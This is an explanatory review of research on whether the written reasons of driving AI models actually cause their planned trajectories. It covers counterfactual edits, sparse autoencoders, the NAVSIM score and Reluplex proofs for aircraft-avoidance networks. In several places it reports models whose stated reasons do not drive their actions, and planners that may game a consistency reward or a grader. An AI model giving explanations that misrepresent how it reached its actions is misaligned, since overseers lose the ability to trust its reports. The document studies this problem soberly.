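When the model was rewarded only for giving good reasons, its written reasons improved greatly but matched its driving plan less well. A developer who looked only at the grades for the reasons would have thought the model was becoming easier to understand. Rewarding consistency between the reasons and the plan fixed the mismatch, but a model can earn that reward by adjusting its text to fit a plan it would have made anyway.

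### Editing the reason and leaving the scene alone

The direct test is to change the model's written reason, keep everything else the same and see whether the plan changes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four models that connect text to action in different ways.

Manalu and colleagues tested four models. They report that the first two, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, share an architecture, but that Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested was not. The third, *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025), reasons and plans in one model. It writes its text and then continues with tokens for short movements of the car, so the plan follows the text much as one word follows another. In the fourth, ORION,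 the language model gives the planner a list of numbers instead of the text itself.

The team made five kinds of edit to each model's own reasoning:

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with meaningless tokens of the same length.
- Swap: insert a decision from another scene.
- Negate: use a template to reverse the decision, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to continuing because the path is clear.
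- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from moving left to moving right.

Any change of wording might disturb a network slightly, so the team also paraphrased each reason without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect:

effect of edit = distance(edited plan, original plan) − distance(paraphrased plan, original plan)

If negating a reason moves the plan by 0.5 metres on average and paraphrasing it moves the plan by 0.2, the effect is the difference, 0.3 metres. Each distance is the average displacement error (ADE) between two plans from the same model, so it measures change in the plan rather than driving quality. For scale, the team also measured how far the plan moved when they blanked the camera images. Each model ran on one or both of two sets of recordings, DriveLM with 799 scenes and PhysicalAI-AV with 349.

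| Model and recordings | Delete (m) | Filler (m) | Swap (m) | Negate (m) | Rewrite (m) | Blank cameras (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.037 | 0.261 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | 0.107 | −0.018 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.483 | 3.24 |
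| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.600 | 0.639 | 3.28 |

Deleting AutoVLA's text had more effect than replacing it with the wrong text. On DriveLM, deleting the reason had 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while swapping in another scene's decision had less than 1 per cent. ORION behaved similarly, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Both models seem to depend much more on having something where the text goes than on the text's content.

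Rewriting the decision changed Alpamayo-R1's plan by 15 per cent of the camera effect, but swapping or negating it did little. Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, at 14 to 19 per cent. Reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation for the difference, and an encouraging one, because it suggests that training can make a plan more sensitive to the text. Yet deleting the text from Alpamayo-1.5 barely changed its plan, even though a false reason can push the plan off course.

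The effects are small in absolute terms too. If a car travelling at 10 m/s planned to brake to a stop in four seconds, and negating the reason made it continue at the same speed instead, the two plans would be about 14 metres apart on average over six seconds. Many of the edited decisions were small sideways movements, for which half a metre would be a full response, so the averages across all edits should be lower than that. But if reversing a decision to stop regularly reversed the plan, they should still be well above 0.6 metres.

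Blanking the cameras is also a harsh comparison, since it removes the road as well as whatever the sentence was about. A fair objection to the whole test is that ignoring a false sentence can be good driving. If the cameras show a truck on the left and someone has edited the text to recommend going left, most passengers would want the planner to follow the cameras. I accept this as a point about safety, but a planner that follows the cameras whenever they disagree with the text isn't getting its path from the text, so the text still doesn't explain the path.

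### Removing the object that the reason names

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the camera images the object that each model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA.

The new reasons consistently left out the missing object, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. The plans did not always match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 had moved right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, its text recommended moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. The paper does not report how often such mismatches occur.

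A simpler comparison used the models' unedited outputs. Whenever a model's text specified left or right, the team checked whether the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. ORION's text specified a side too rarely to judge how well its paths matched.

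The Alpamayo result may look worse than it is. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane to pass a truck and still end up to the right of where it was first pointing. Alpamayo's reasons often describe such movements, and an endpoint several seconds later is a poor way to detect them. This might also explain why NVIDIA, which checked individual actions, measured a consistency of 0.85 on a small model.

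AutoVLA's text and path agree about nine times in ten, yet replacing the text with a different decision barely changes the path. The text and path could both follow from the driving instruction the model receives. If the instruction is to turn left, the model would write "left" and plan a left turn, so the agreement doesn't show whether one produced the other.

### Causal questions and contradictory reasons

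*CausalDriveBench* tests whether VLAs can reason about cause and effect in traffic. It divides what the cameras see into three groups. At a junction, a green light is active because the car would behave differently without it. A pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is dormant because they would affect the car if they stepped into the road. A van parked off to the side is a distractor. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such scenes, for example whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

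The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8. Alpamayo-1.5, from the same family, scored 36.9. The benchmark counts an answer in the wrong format as an error, and a model trained to write one sentence about driving may have become bad at answering questions, so a score below chance doesn't necessarily mean that a model has causes backwards.

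Across the 13 models, how well a model answered causal questions was almost uncorrelated with how well it predicted the recorded trajectory. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest trajectory error, 0.68 metres, and came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, though, this comparison could easily miss a moderate correlation in either direction.

The benchmark also asked models to plan for a changed scene, such as the same junction with a red light. This is a demanding test, since the text describes a red light while the images still show a green one. ORION returned practically the same trajectory 98.7 per cent of the time. Others overreacted. ImpromptuVLA's error rose from 1.27 metres for the recorded scenes to 5.69 metres for the changed ones. WiseAD did best, changing its plan sensibly in 49 per cent of cases.

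In a smaller experiment, the researchers took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and replaced models' reasons with five contradictory ones, which called for caution, emergency braking, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The trajectories of Alpamayo-1.5 and another driving model, OpenREAD, hardly changed as long as the images were available. When the images were hidden, OpenREAD began to follow the text, and more clearly when its motion history was hidden too. Alpamayo-1.5 didn't follow the text even with both hidden.

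That last result is hard to reconcile with the KAIST study, where false reasons did change Alpamayo-1.5's plans. The KAIST figures deserve more weight because they cover 349 scenes, while this experiment covers one. The KAIST team also checked its method by feeding each model its own unedited text. In this experiment, Alpamayo-1.5 ignored the text even when it had no other information to use, which might mean that the new text never properly reached the trajectory module.

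### Why the text can go unused

The training objective explains much of this. In the second stage, Alpamayo-R1 learns to make the labelled reason and the recorded plan as probable as possible. The objective splits into two parts:

log P(reason, plan | scene) = log P(reason | scene) + log P(plan | reason, scene)

The first part rewards writing the right sentence, and the second rewards producing the right plan given the scene and the sentence. If the scene alone is enough to determine the plan, the model can do as well as possible on both parts without using the sentence to plan. For example, when a car is already braking toward a red light, the images and its recent motion are enough to predict that it will stop, so the sentence "Stop for the red light" adds no useful information. Causal confusion arises in a similar way.

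The sentence is useful when a scene allows more than one reasonable plan, such as when a van is blocking the lane and a driver could either wait or go around it. NVIDIA's labellers saw what the driver did next, so the labelled reason indicates which option the model should reproduce. Training therefore rewards using the text in such scenes, which may be why the Alpamayo models respond to its meaning at all. On the road, the model writes the sentence without seeing the future, but the sentence could still commit it to one option. If this is right, editing the sentence should have the largest effect in scenes with two reasonable plans, and averages over hundreds of mostly routine scenes would hide that pattern.

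Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Song and colleagues (2025) that reached a similar conclusion by changing what models were trained on. Models trained without written reasoning, or even without images, could still plan well, but they got worse without the other information they normally received as text. Song and colleagues called the written reasoning a by-product.

### Training a planner with a faithfulness critic

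Developers can add a reward for consistency between the text and the plan if ordinary training doesn't require it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, went further than NVIDIA's check on the final action. They first compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The trajectories often improved even where a human judge found that the reasons had stayed the same or become worse.

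Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then produces a trajectory. A critic called Pinocchio checks five links:

1. Does the description fit the images?
2. Does the justification fit the description?
3. Does the decision fit the justification?
4. Does the trajectory fit the decision?
5. Does the trajectory fit the justification?

For each link, the critic estimates the probability c that the two parts are consistent. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the planner's reward is

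reward = −ADE + Σ log c

If c is 0.9 for all five links, the sum is −0.53. If one link drops to 0.1, the sum falls to −2.72, so a single contradiction lowers the sum sharply even when the rest of the text is fine.

The team trained the planner on American recordings and tested it open-loop on new recordings from Germany and the United States. An output counts as consistent only if all five links hold.

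| Training | ADE, Germany (m) | Consistent, Germany (%) | ADE, US (m) | Consistent, US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.117 | 27.7 | 5.475 | 31.8 |
| Reward for low ADE | 4.169 | 43.4 | 3.745 | 47.4 |
| Judge compares reasons with reference | 4.282 | 57.5 | 3.800 | 62.4 |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 | 61.4 | 3.858 | 64.8 |

Compared with rewarding low ADE alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by about 18 percentage points and made ADE 3 to 4 per cent worse. That increase in error is small, although the tests don't show how it would affect closed-loop driving. The advantage over the simpler judge is only 2 to 4 points. The same AI model, Gemini, labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini scores highly.

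Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They edited fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 German scenes and counted how often a planner's reasons and trajectory were both appropriate to the hazard. Every planner failed in more than nine scenes out of ten. Pinocchio's planner succeeded in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6 per cent. Foutter and colleagues call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it is a difference between about five scenes and three.

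Consistency is also weaker than faithfulness, as the paper acknowledges. If the plan came from the text, all five links would hold, but they can also hold when the planner works out its path from the images and the text happens to match. AutoVLA looks like a case of this, because its directions match but swapping the decisions makes little difference to its plan. The team hasn't yet repeated the KAIST edits on its own planner. Doing so would show whether Pinocchio made the plan depend on the text or only made the two agree more often.

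### Better driving from text that isn't the cause

Defenders of written reasoning also argue that it can be useful even if the plan doesn't depend on it. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves performance, whether or not it is faithful. Learning to write "yield to the cyclist" may force a network to represent cyclists and right of way more clearly, and the planner can then use those representations directly. UniAD's map and forecasting tasks seem to have helped its planner in much the same way.

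In the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, NVIDIA researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that written reasoning may be most useful as an aid during training. OneVL, one of the systems they cover, replaces the written reasoning with a few internal tokens. It scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds, while a version that wrote its reasoning out scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. The KAIST result for Alpamayo-1.5 also supports this, since deleting the written reason changed the model's plan no more than paraphrasing it did. If closed-loop tests confirmed this, NVIDIA could train the model with written reasons but skip the 70 milliseconds of writing them when it drives.

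One compromise is for the model to write down its reasoning only when that helps. *AdaThinkDrive* (2025) found that reasoning in simple scenes often adds computation without improving decisions. Its model learns when to reason and when to plan directly, which reduced computing time by 14 per cent compared with reasoning every time.

All this supports training driving models on reasons, but not showing those reasons to people as the cause of what the car did. The stronger the functional argument is, the weaker the case for treating the text as an explanation.

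### What written reasons can still be used for

The object-removal test suggests that the text is useful for searching recordings. Because the text tracks what is in the images, engineers can look for scenes where it mentions a cyclist, or where it leaves out one who was there. An omission is only weak evidence that the model missed the cyclist, since a one-sentence reason leaves out most of what the model detects.

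Developers can also use the written reasons as an alarm. If the text describes yielding but the trajectory accelerates, at least one of them is wrong. Tang and colleagues recommend checking such conflicts without assuming that either the text or the trajectory is correct. For the Alpamayo models, an alarm based on left and right endpoints would go off about half the time, so developers would first need a better measure of agreement.

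*Counterfactual VLA* drafts a series of simple actions, then reasons in writing about what they might lead to and revises them if necessary before finalizing the plan. An engineer can compare the plan before and after the written criticism. But the revision might come from processing the images a second time. Engineers could again test this by editing the criticism and seeing whether the revision changes.

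After a crash, investigators could use the sentence the model wrote as a lead, but not as proof of why the car acted as it did. If the car hit a pedestrian and the sentence read "continue because the road is clear", they would have grounds to suspect that the model had missed the pedestrian. To test this, they would have to rerun the recorded scene with the sentence changed, then with the pedestrian removed, and compare the trajectories.

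## Reading an unmodified driving network with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can examine the numbers a planner computes to produce a trajectory instead of relying on the reasons a model writes. They keep whichever network drives best and train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the first network's internal activity into features. Unlike CW-Net's concept layer, an SAE needs no labels, so people have to name its features afterwards.

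### How a sparse autoencoder works

At a chosen layer, the planner's activity for one scene is a list of numbers, x. The SAE re-expresses that list using a learned set of features:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc × x, k))

x̂ = W_dec × z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder weights W_enc give every feature a score. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative scores among those k to zero. The decoder weights W_dec rebuild the activity from the remaining values z. The loss is the squared difference between the original activity x and the rebuilt activity x̂. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce this loss over many scenes, while the planner stays frozen. Developers usually add a term that reactivates features that have stopped responding.

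Suppose a layer has two units and the SAE has three features, with k = 1. For simplicity, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, and the names are invented.

| Feature | Direction | Score when x = (3, 4) | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | (1, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Red light | (0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 | 5 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the loss is zero. An engineer who looked only at the first unit couldn't tell whether its value of 3 came from a car or a pedestrian. For x = (3, 3), the pedestrian feature has the highest score again, at 4.2, but the decoder returns (2.52, 3.36), so the loss is 0.36 and the SAE's description of the scene is incomplete.

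Researchers can use the same equations to steer a feature. They raise its value, decode the result and run the rest of the planner on the decoded activity. In the example, raising "pedestrian" from 5 to 6 changes the activity from (3, 4) to (3.6, 4.8). They can also remove a feature by setting its value to zero.

To undo superposition, an SAE usually has more features than the layer has units. Gagvani and colleagues used 384 features for a layer of 384 numbers, which leaves little room to separate superposed features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the whole rationale for SAEs, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern networks can be read directly. After Cammarata retrained an old image classifier with ordinary architectural improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy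 to interpret. Nobody has shown this for driving networks, but it suggests comparing SAE features with the planner's own units before assuming that the features are clearer.

### Clusters that match the planner's inputs

Gagvani and colleagues trained SAEs on their own planner, which chooses among 50 candidate trajectories using one front camera, the car's past motion and a route instruction. The planner was competitive in open-loop tests, with an ADE of 1.40 metres on Waymo's recordings of rare situations, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 for three other planners. They designed it to combine all its information into a single list of numbers before proposing trajectories, which made it unusually convenient to analyse with SAEs.

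To look for structure, they set aside features that responded in very few scenes or in most of them. They then grouped those that tended to respond in the same scenes. Four clusters emerged:

- 64 features for driving straight at low speed or standing still
- 34 features for driving straight at high speed
- 36 features for left turns
- 27 features for right turns

The grouping was reasonably stable. A different clustering method put 94.3 per cent of the features in the same groups, though a looser threshold merged nearly all of them into one group.

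When the researchers assigned each scene to its most active cluster, they recovered the route instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy. But the planner receives that instruction as an input, as three numbers that mark straight, left or right. Recovering it a few layers later shows that the SAE preserved it, but doesn't show how the planner interprets a street. Speed, which separates the two straight-driving clusters, is also an input.

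The headline accuracy also hides weaker results on turns. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns. Together with the headline figure, these imply that straight driving makes up between 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes, so a method that always answered "straight" would be right that often.

An investigator most wants to know how the planner uses the camera, but the clusters mostly describe the other inputs. The features contain visual information, but in the team's test with recombined inputs, only about a third of their variation depended on the image at all.

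### Red lights, stop signs and steering by hand

The team tested the visual part by editing camera images while keeping past motion and route fixed. They used an object detector and a vision-language model to propose suitable edits for 615 of 1,000 scenes, and an image generator to make them. The edits included 193 lights changed from green to red, 145 added pedestrians and 46 added stop signs.

In one example, changing a traffic light to red sharply altered a handful of features and changed the plan from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign shortened another plan. These interventions show that the planner can respond to the right objects, but the paper doesn't report how often a red light produced a stop. Some edits also changed more than they should have. In one case, the image generator added a badly placed stop sign and deleted some parked cars.

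A feature can respond to a red light without helping to stop the car. The team therefore manually raised one feature at a time and measured the change in planned braking. Raising a feature that helps to stop the car should increase braking if a red light increases the feature's value, and reduce braking if the light reduces that value.

The direction was right in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Gagvani and colleagues call this relationship moderate, but it is weak. These results are for the features that responded most strongly to each edit, where a link should have been easiest to find.

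Some individual features did have dependable effects. Raising feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested, by 0.7 standard deviations on average, even though the feature belongs to the cluster for driving straight at high speed. An engineer who named it after the scenes in which it responds might call it "fast road" and would not guess that raising it increases braking. This may make sense, since a car has to be moving to brake, but the scenes a feature responds to and its effect on driving need to be tested separately.

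A wider comparison shows the same problem. For 270 features, the team checked whether each one's correlation with braking in ordinary recordings had the same sign as the change in braking when they raised the feature. The signs agreed 56.7 per cent of the time for braking and only 40.3 per cent for the curvature of the path.

### A small gain in choosing trajectories

Gagvani and colleagues also used the SAE features to improve the planner's choice of trajectory. The planner's scoring step often misses the best candidate, and its choice ranked 16.7 out of 50 on average by closeness to the human path. The team left the planner unchanged and trained a small adapter to predict the errors in its scores from the features, the candidate trajectory and the original score.

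| Input to the adapter | Average rank of chosen trajectory | Reduction in ADE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 16.7 | – |
| Planner's raw activity | 16.2 | 2.74 |
| New encoder trained for this task | 16.1 | 2.86 |
| SAE features | 15.6 | 3.44 |

A 3.44 per cent reduction is about 5 centimetres. Raw activity gave 80 per cent of that gain, so the SAE added roughly one centimetre. That might be less than the difference between two training runs of the same adapter, and the paper reports only one figure for each version. The team also used the same validation recordings to decide when to stop training and to measure the result, which may make all three adapters look better than they are.

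Even a large gain would say little about readability, because an adapter can use a feature that no person understands.

### The NAVSIM driving score

The other main study measured how its edits changed a driving score from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded city driving. The planner receives a scene and outputs a four-second trajectory. A simulator moves the car along this trajectory while other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* states that the policy and its surroundings don't influence each other, so the test is closer to open-loop than closed-loop.

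The current score, known as EPDMS, is written out in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

- NC, DAC, DDC and TLC check four rules: no at-fault collision, staying in the drivable area, driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights.
- EP is progress along the route. According to *MORE* (2026), NAVSIM measures it against a safe upper bound estimated by a rule-based planner.
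- TTC checks that the car keeps enough time in hand before a possible collision.
- LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC are two measures of comfort.

If a plan obeys all four rules, makes 60 per cent of the possible progress and does everything else perfectly, it scores (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.875. If the same plan leaves the road, DAC becomes zero and so does the whole score. Losing another 10 percentage points of progress would lower the score by only 0.031. The formula therefore favours cautious plans, which matters for the results below.

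*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced this version of the benchmark. It adds a second stage that tests the planner on pre-generated synthetic views of situations that could follow, giving more weight to those near where its first plan ended. OpenDriveLab's *Autonomous Grand Challenge NAVSIM v2 End to End Driving Challenge* gives an R² of 0.8 for the benchmark's agreement with closed-loop simulation. This makes it a much better measure than displacement error, but it still doesn't test how the planner handles the consequences of a long series of its own decisions.

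### A "car ahead" feature and an unused camera

Motzkus and Bernhard applied SAEs to two planners built by other groups, GTRS and iPad. GTRS won the NAVSIM v2 Challenge. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains that GTRS scores thousands of stock trajectories, along with 100 generated for the scene, and follows the one with the highest score. A separate output, called a head, predicts each part of the driving score. iPad refines a set of proposed trajectories and mainly predicts the overall score, so its decisions are harder to break down.

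Motzkus and Bernhard placed the SAE just before the scoring step, where every candidate trajectory has its own list of features. To name a feature, they looked at the scenes that activated it most strongly, grouped it with similar features and drew a heat map for it alone. They acknowledge that many features have no clear name and that the heat maps can mislead, for example when a feature responds to the weather.

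They also distinguish whether a feature is active from whether it matters. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active because the car could have turned left, but it counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight. A list of active features would not show this, and neither would a list of CW-Net's active concepts.

To measure a feature's effect, the pair replaced its value with its average and recorded the change in each head. A group of features for "car ahead" affected every head. Their influence on the collision heads grew much stronger for trajectories likely to hit the car in front, as it should. But one of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light head.

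Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the recordings, where a car stopped close ahead often coincides with a junction or a red light. That would make it a shortcut. Feature 58 might also respond to the traffic lights, since its name is based on a small set of scenes. Erasing the light from an image while leaving the car in place would help test this. Either way, the shortcut can't have hurt GTRS's performance much on this benchmark, where its traffic-light compliance was already 99.9 per cent.

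The finding about iPad is simpler and more convincing. Removing the rear camera's image did not change the features, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. They suspect that other planners trained on NAVSIM also ignore the rear camera. One possible reason is that NAVSIM counts only collisions for which the planner's car is at fault, so traffic approaching from behind seldom affects the score. Some planners may still use the camera. *Driving on Registers* (2026) shows another NAVSIM planner whose scoring attention fell on the rear camera as the car crossed a junction, although attention alone doesn't prove that the camera affected the plan.

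### Switching off three features

The most striking result came from removing features 177, 59 and 71 from GTRS in every scene.

| Measure | With SAE | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
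| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original planner, without an SAE, scored 0.524, so removing the features improved the score by 0.069 without retraining. The edited planner made less progress but stayed on the road more often, and examples in the paper show it replacing risky plans with more moderate ones.

Motzkus and Bernhard picked feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they were closely correlated with it. They don't report which recordings they used to make that choice. If they used the evaluation scenes, the improvement comes partly from fitting the edit to the test and could shrink on new roads. Choosing the features on training recordings and running the evaluation once would avoid this problem.

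It would also remove other sets of three features for comparison. Inserting an SAE without editing anything already moved the driving score considerably, as these results for the same type of SAE show:

| Features | Active at once | Variation reproduced (%) | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1 | 0.418 |
| 256 (used for the removal) | 64 | 99.5 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0 | 0.510 |
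| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2 | 0.552 |

The unedited versions score between 0.418 and 0.552, a wider spread than the 0.096 gained by removing the three features. One of them beat the original planner, although it was not intended to improve performance. The edited planner still has the highest score, which is some evidence in its favour, but without testing random removals for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the choice of features.

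The planner also started from an oddly low baseline, staying in the drivable area 74.6 per cent of the time with the SAE in place. Li and colleagues report 95 to 98 per cent for GTRS in the first stage of NAVSIM's difficult scenes and 89 to 91 per cent in the second. The two groups may have used different scenes or versions, but the removal could have repaired a weakness that a better-performing copy of GTRS doesn't have. Developers could also try to make GTRS more cautious without an SAE, by giving less weight to its separate prediction of progress.

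The paper doesn't interpret the three features. Its result is useful for repairing a planner but doesn't yet explain it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as one that is localized, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by intervention. Three features are a small enough part of the planner to count as localized, and removing them is an intervention. But nobody knows what they represent or how they combine to produce risky plans, so an engineer couldn't predict on which roads removing them would do harm.

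### What the features leave out

The chosen SAE reproduced 99.5 per cent of the variation in GTRS's activity, yet inserting it lowered the driving score by 5 per cent. A small part of the activity can evidently affect the choice of trajectory considerably. If that part concerns rare situations, training an SAE on ordinary driving would do little to make it reproduce that part, because rare scenes contribute little to the average loss. Gagvani and colleagues don't report how accurately their SAEs reproduced the planner's activity.

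The list of features found in a given planner also depends on the SAE size the researcher chooses. Motzkus and Bernhard found that larger SAEs spread information about speed and direction over several features, and they worried that the SAE would memorize particular drives, since NAVSIM contains many frames from the same ones. They chose 256 features as a compromise.

The planner's design also affects what an SAE can show. The traffic-light head gives its maximum score when the scene has no traffic light, so a search for the highest-scoring scenes returns ordinary empty roads. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest building future heads to detect violations instead, which would mean changing the planner to make it easier to interpret.

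Neither study tested an edited planner in closed-loop driving. Motzkus and Bernhard refer to "improved closed-loop behavior", but they correctly call NAVSIM an open-loop benchmark in their introduction. A planner that gives up progress for safety might perform well for four seconds and then block a junction for a minute.

Researchers have studied the internal workings of language models for longer than those of driving networks, and with far more money. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the AI company Anthropic was shifting its focus from complete accounts of how networks work, which have proven difficult, to more immediate safety uses. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

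### What developers could promise before deployment

A developer who builds a planner around a concept layer can promise that the planner's choice will pass through the named units in every future scene, even if some of the names are wrong. A developer who uses an SAE to study an unmodified planner can only report the features found so far in the recordings examined. That planner may also rely on features that nobody has named or on activity that the SAE fails to reproduce.

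An SAE that only observes the network has no effect on driving, so the company can deploy the same network it tested and keep improving the SAE afterwards. If engineers edit features, however, the edited planner is a new one and needs its own safety tests. The same distinction applied when Jeon's team moved from reading a network's forecasts to changing them.

An SAE can also reveal dependencies that no designer would have listed as concepts. It is most useful when engineers can confirm what it finds by other means. For iPad, they can block the rear camera and compare the trajectories. For GTRS, they can collect scenes with a car stopped ahead and no traffic light, and check whether the traffic-light score still falls.

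## Assurance without understanding the network

Engineers can check a sparse autoencoder's findings by changing an input and watching the trajectory, so they may not need the autoencoder at all. On a rival view, safety depends on how a vehicle behaves, and engineers can verify its behavior through proofs or tests without understanding the network.

On this view, a network doesn't need to be readable to be shown safe, because a proof that it never gives a dangerous output holds whether or not anyone knows what its units represent. Readability isn't enough to ensure safety either, since Paleja and colleagues' four-leaf highway tree was easy to follow but still attempted unsafe lane changes. The best-known attempt at proof comes from aviation, while European vehicle approval shows how much regulators rely on testing.

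### A collision-avoidance table replaced by 45 networks

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns of mid-air collisions. ACAS Xu, part of a newer family of such systems, tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its developers computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which could be too large for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers trained neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes to replace the table.

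The system uses seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- θ, the direction to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own, the aircraft's speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The researchers fixed τ at nine values and the previous advisory at five, and trained a network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 ReLU units across six hidden layers. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

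Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that such testing isn't enough for a neural network, because the network could still give a wrong advisory between the tested points.

### Proof by splitting cases

Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property. If it rules out every possible input, the property is proved. A naive search would solve a separate linear problem for each of up to 2^300 activation patterns.

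The earlier four-unit steering network shows why far fewer may be enough. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it never steers left when the car is 0.5 to 2 metres left of the lane centre and points 0 to 10 degrees left. The search for a counterexample runs as follows:

1. Unit A depends on offset + 0.5 × heading, which is at least 0.5 in this range, so A is always on. Unit B depends on the negative of that sum, so B is always off.
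2. Units C and D depend on offset − 0.5 × heading and its negative. That difference runs from −4.5 to 2, so the search has to split into two cases.
3. With C on and D off, the steering angle is −4 × offset − 0.5 × heading. With C off and D on, the formula is the same.
4. The largest value of this formula in the range is −4 × 0.5 − 0 = −2. The car always steers at least 2 degrees to the right, so no counterexample exists.

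Four units allow 16 patterns, but the proof needed only two. Nobody had to work out what unit D is for.

Reluplex uses the same kind of reasoning on a larger scale. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, by allowing a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input while it searches for a solution. It splits a unit into two cases, on and off, only after five attempts to fix the inconsistency. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to fix each of the others as either on or off.

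One property they checked is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft. In symbols, with distances in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then score(clear of conflict) > min(scores of the four turns)

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, taking about 11 minutes for each on average.

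A single property may also cover little. The aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they will meet or pass within a second. Even a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but it doesn't show that the aircraft miss each other. Katz and colleagues leave that for later work, which would have to combine their method with an analysis of how the aircraft move.

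### Proofs, counterexamples and a mistaken property

The team tested ten properties. These six show the range of results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 unfinished | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
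| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 |
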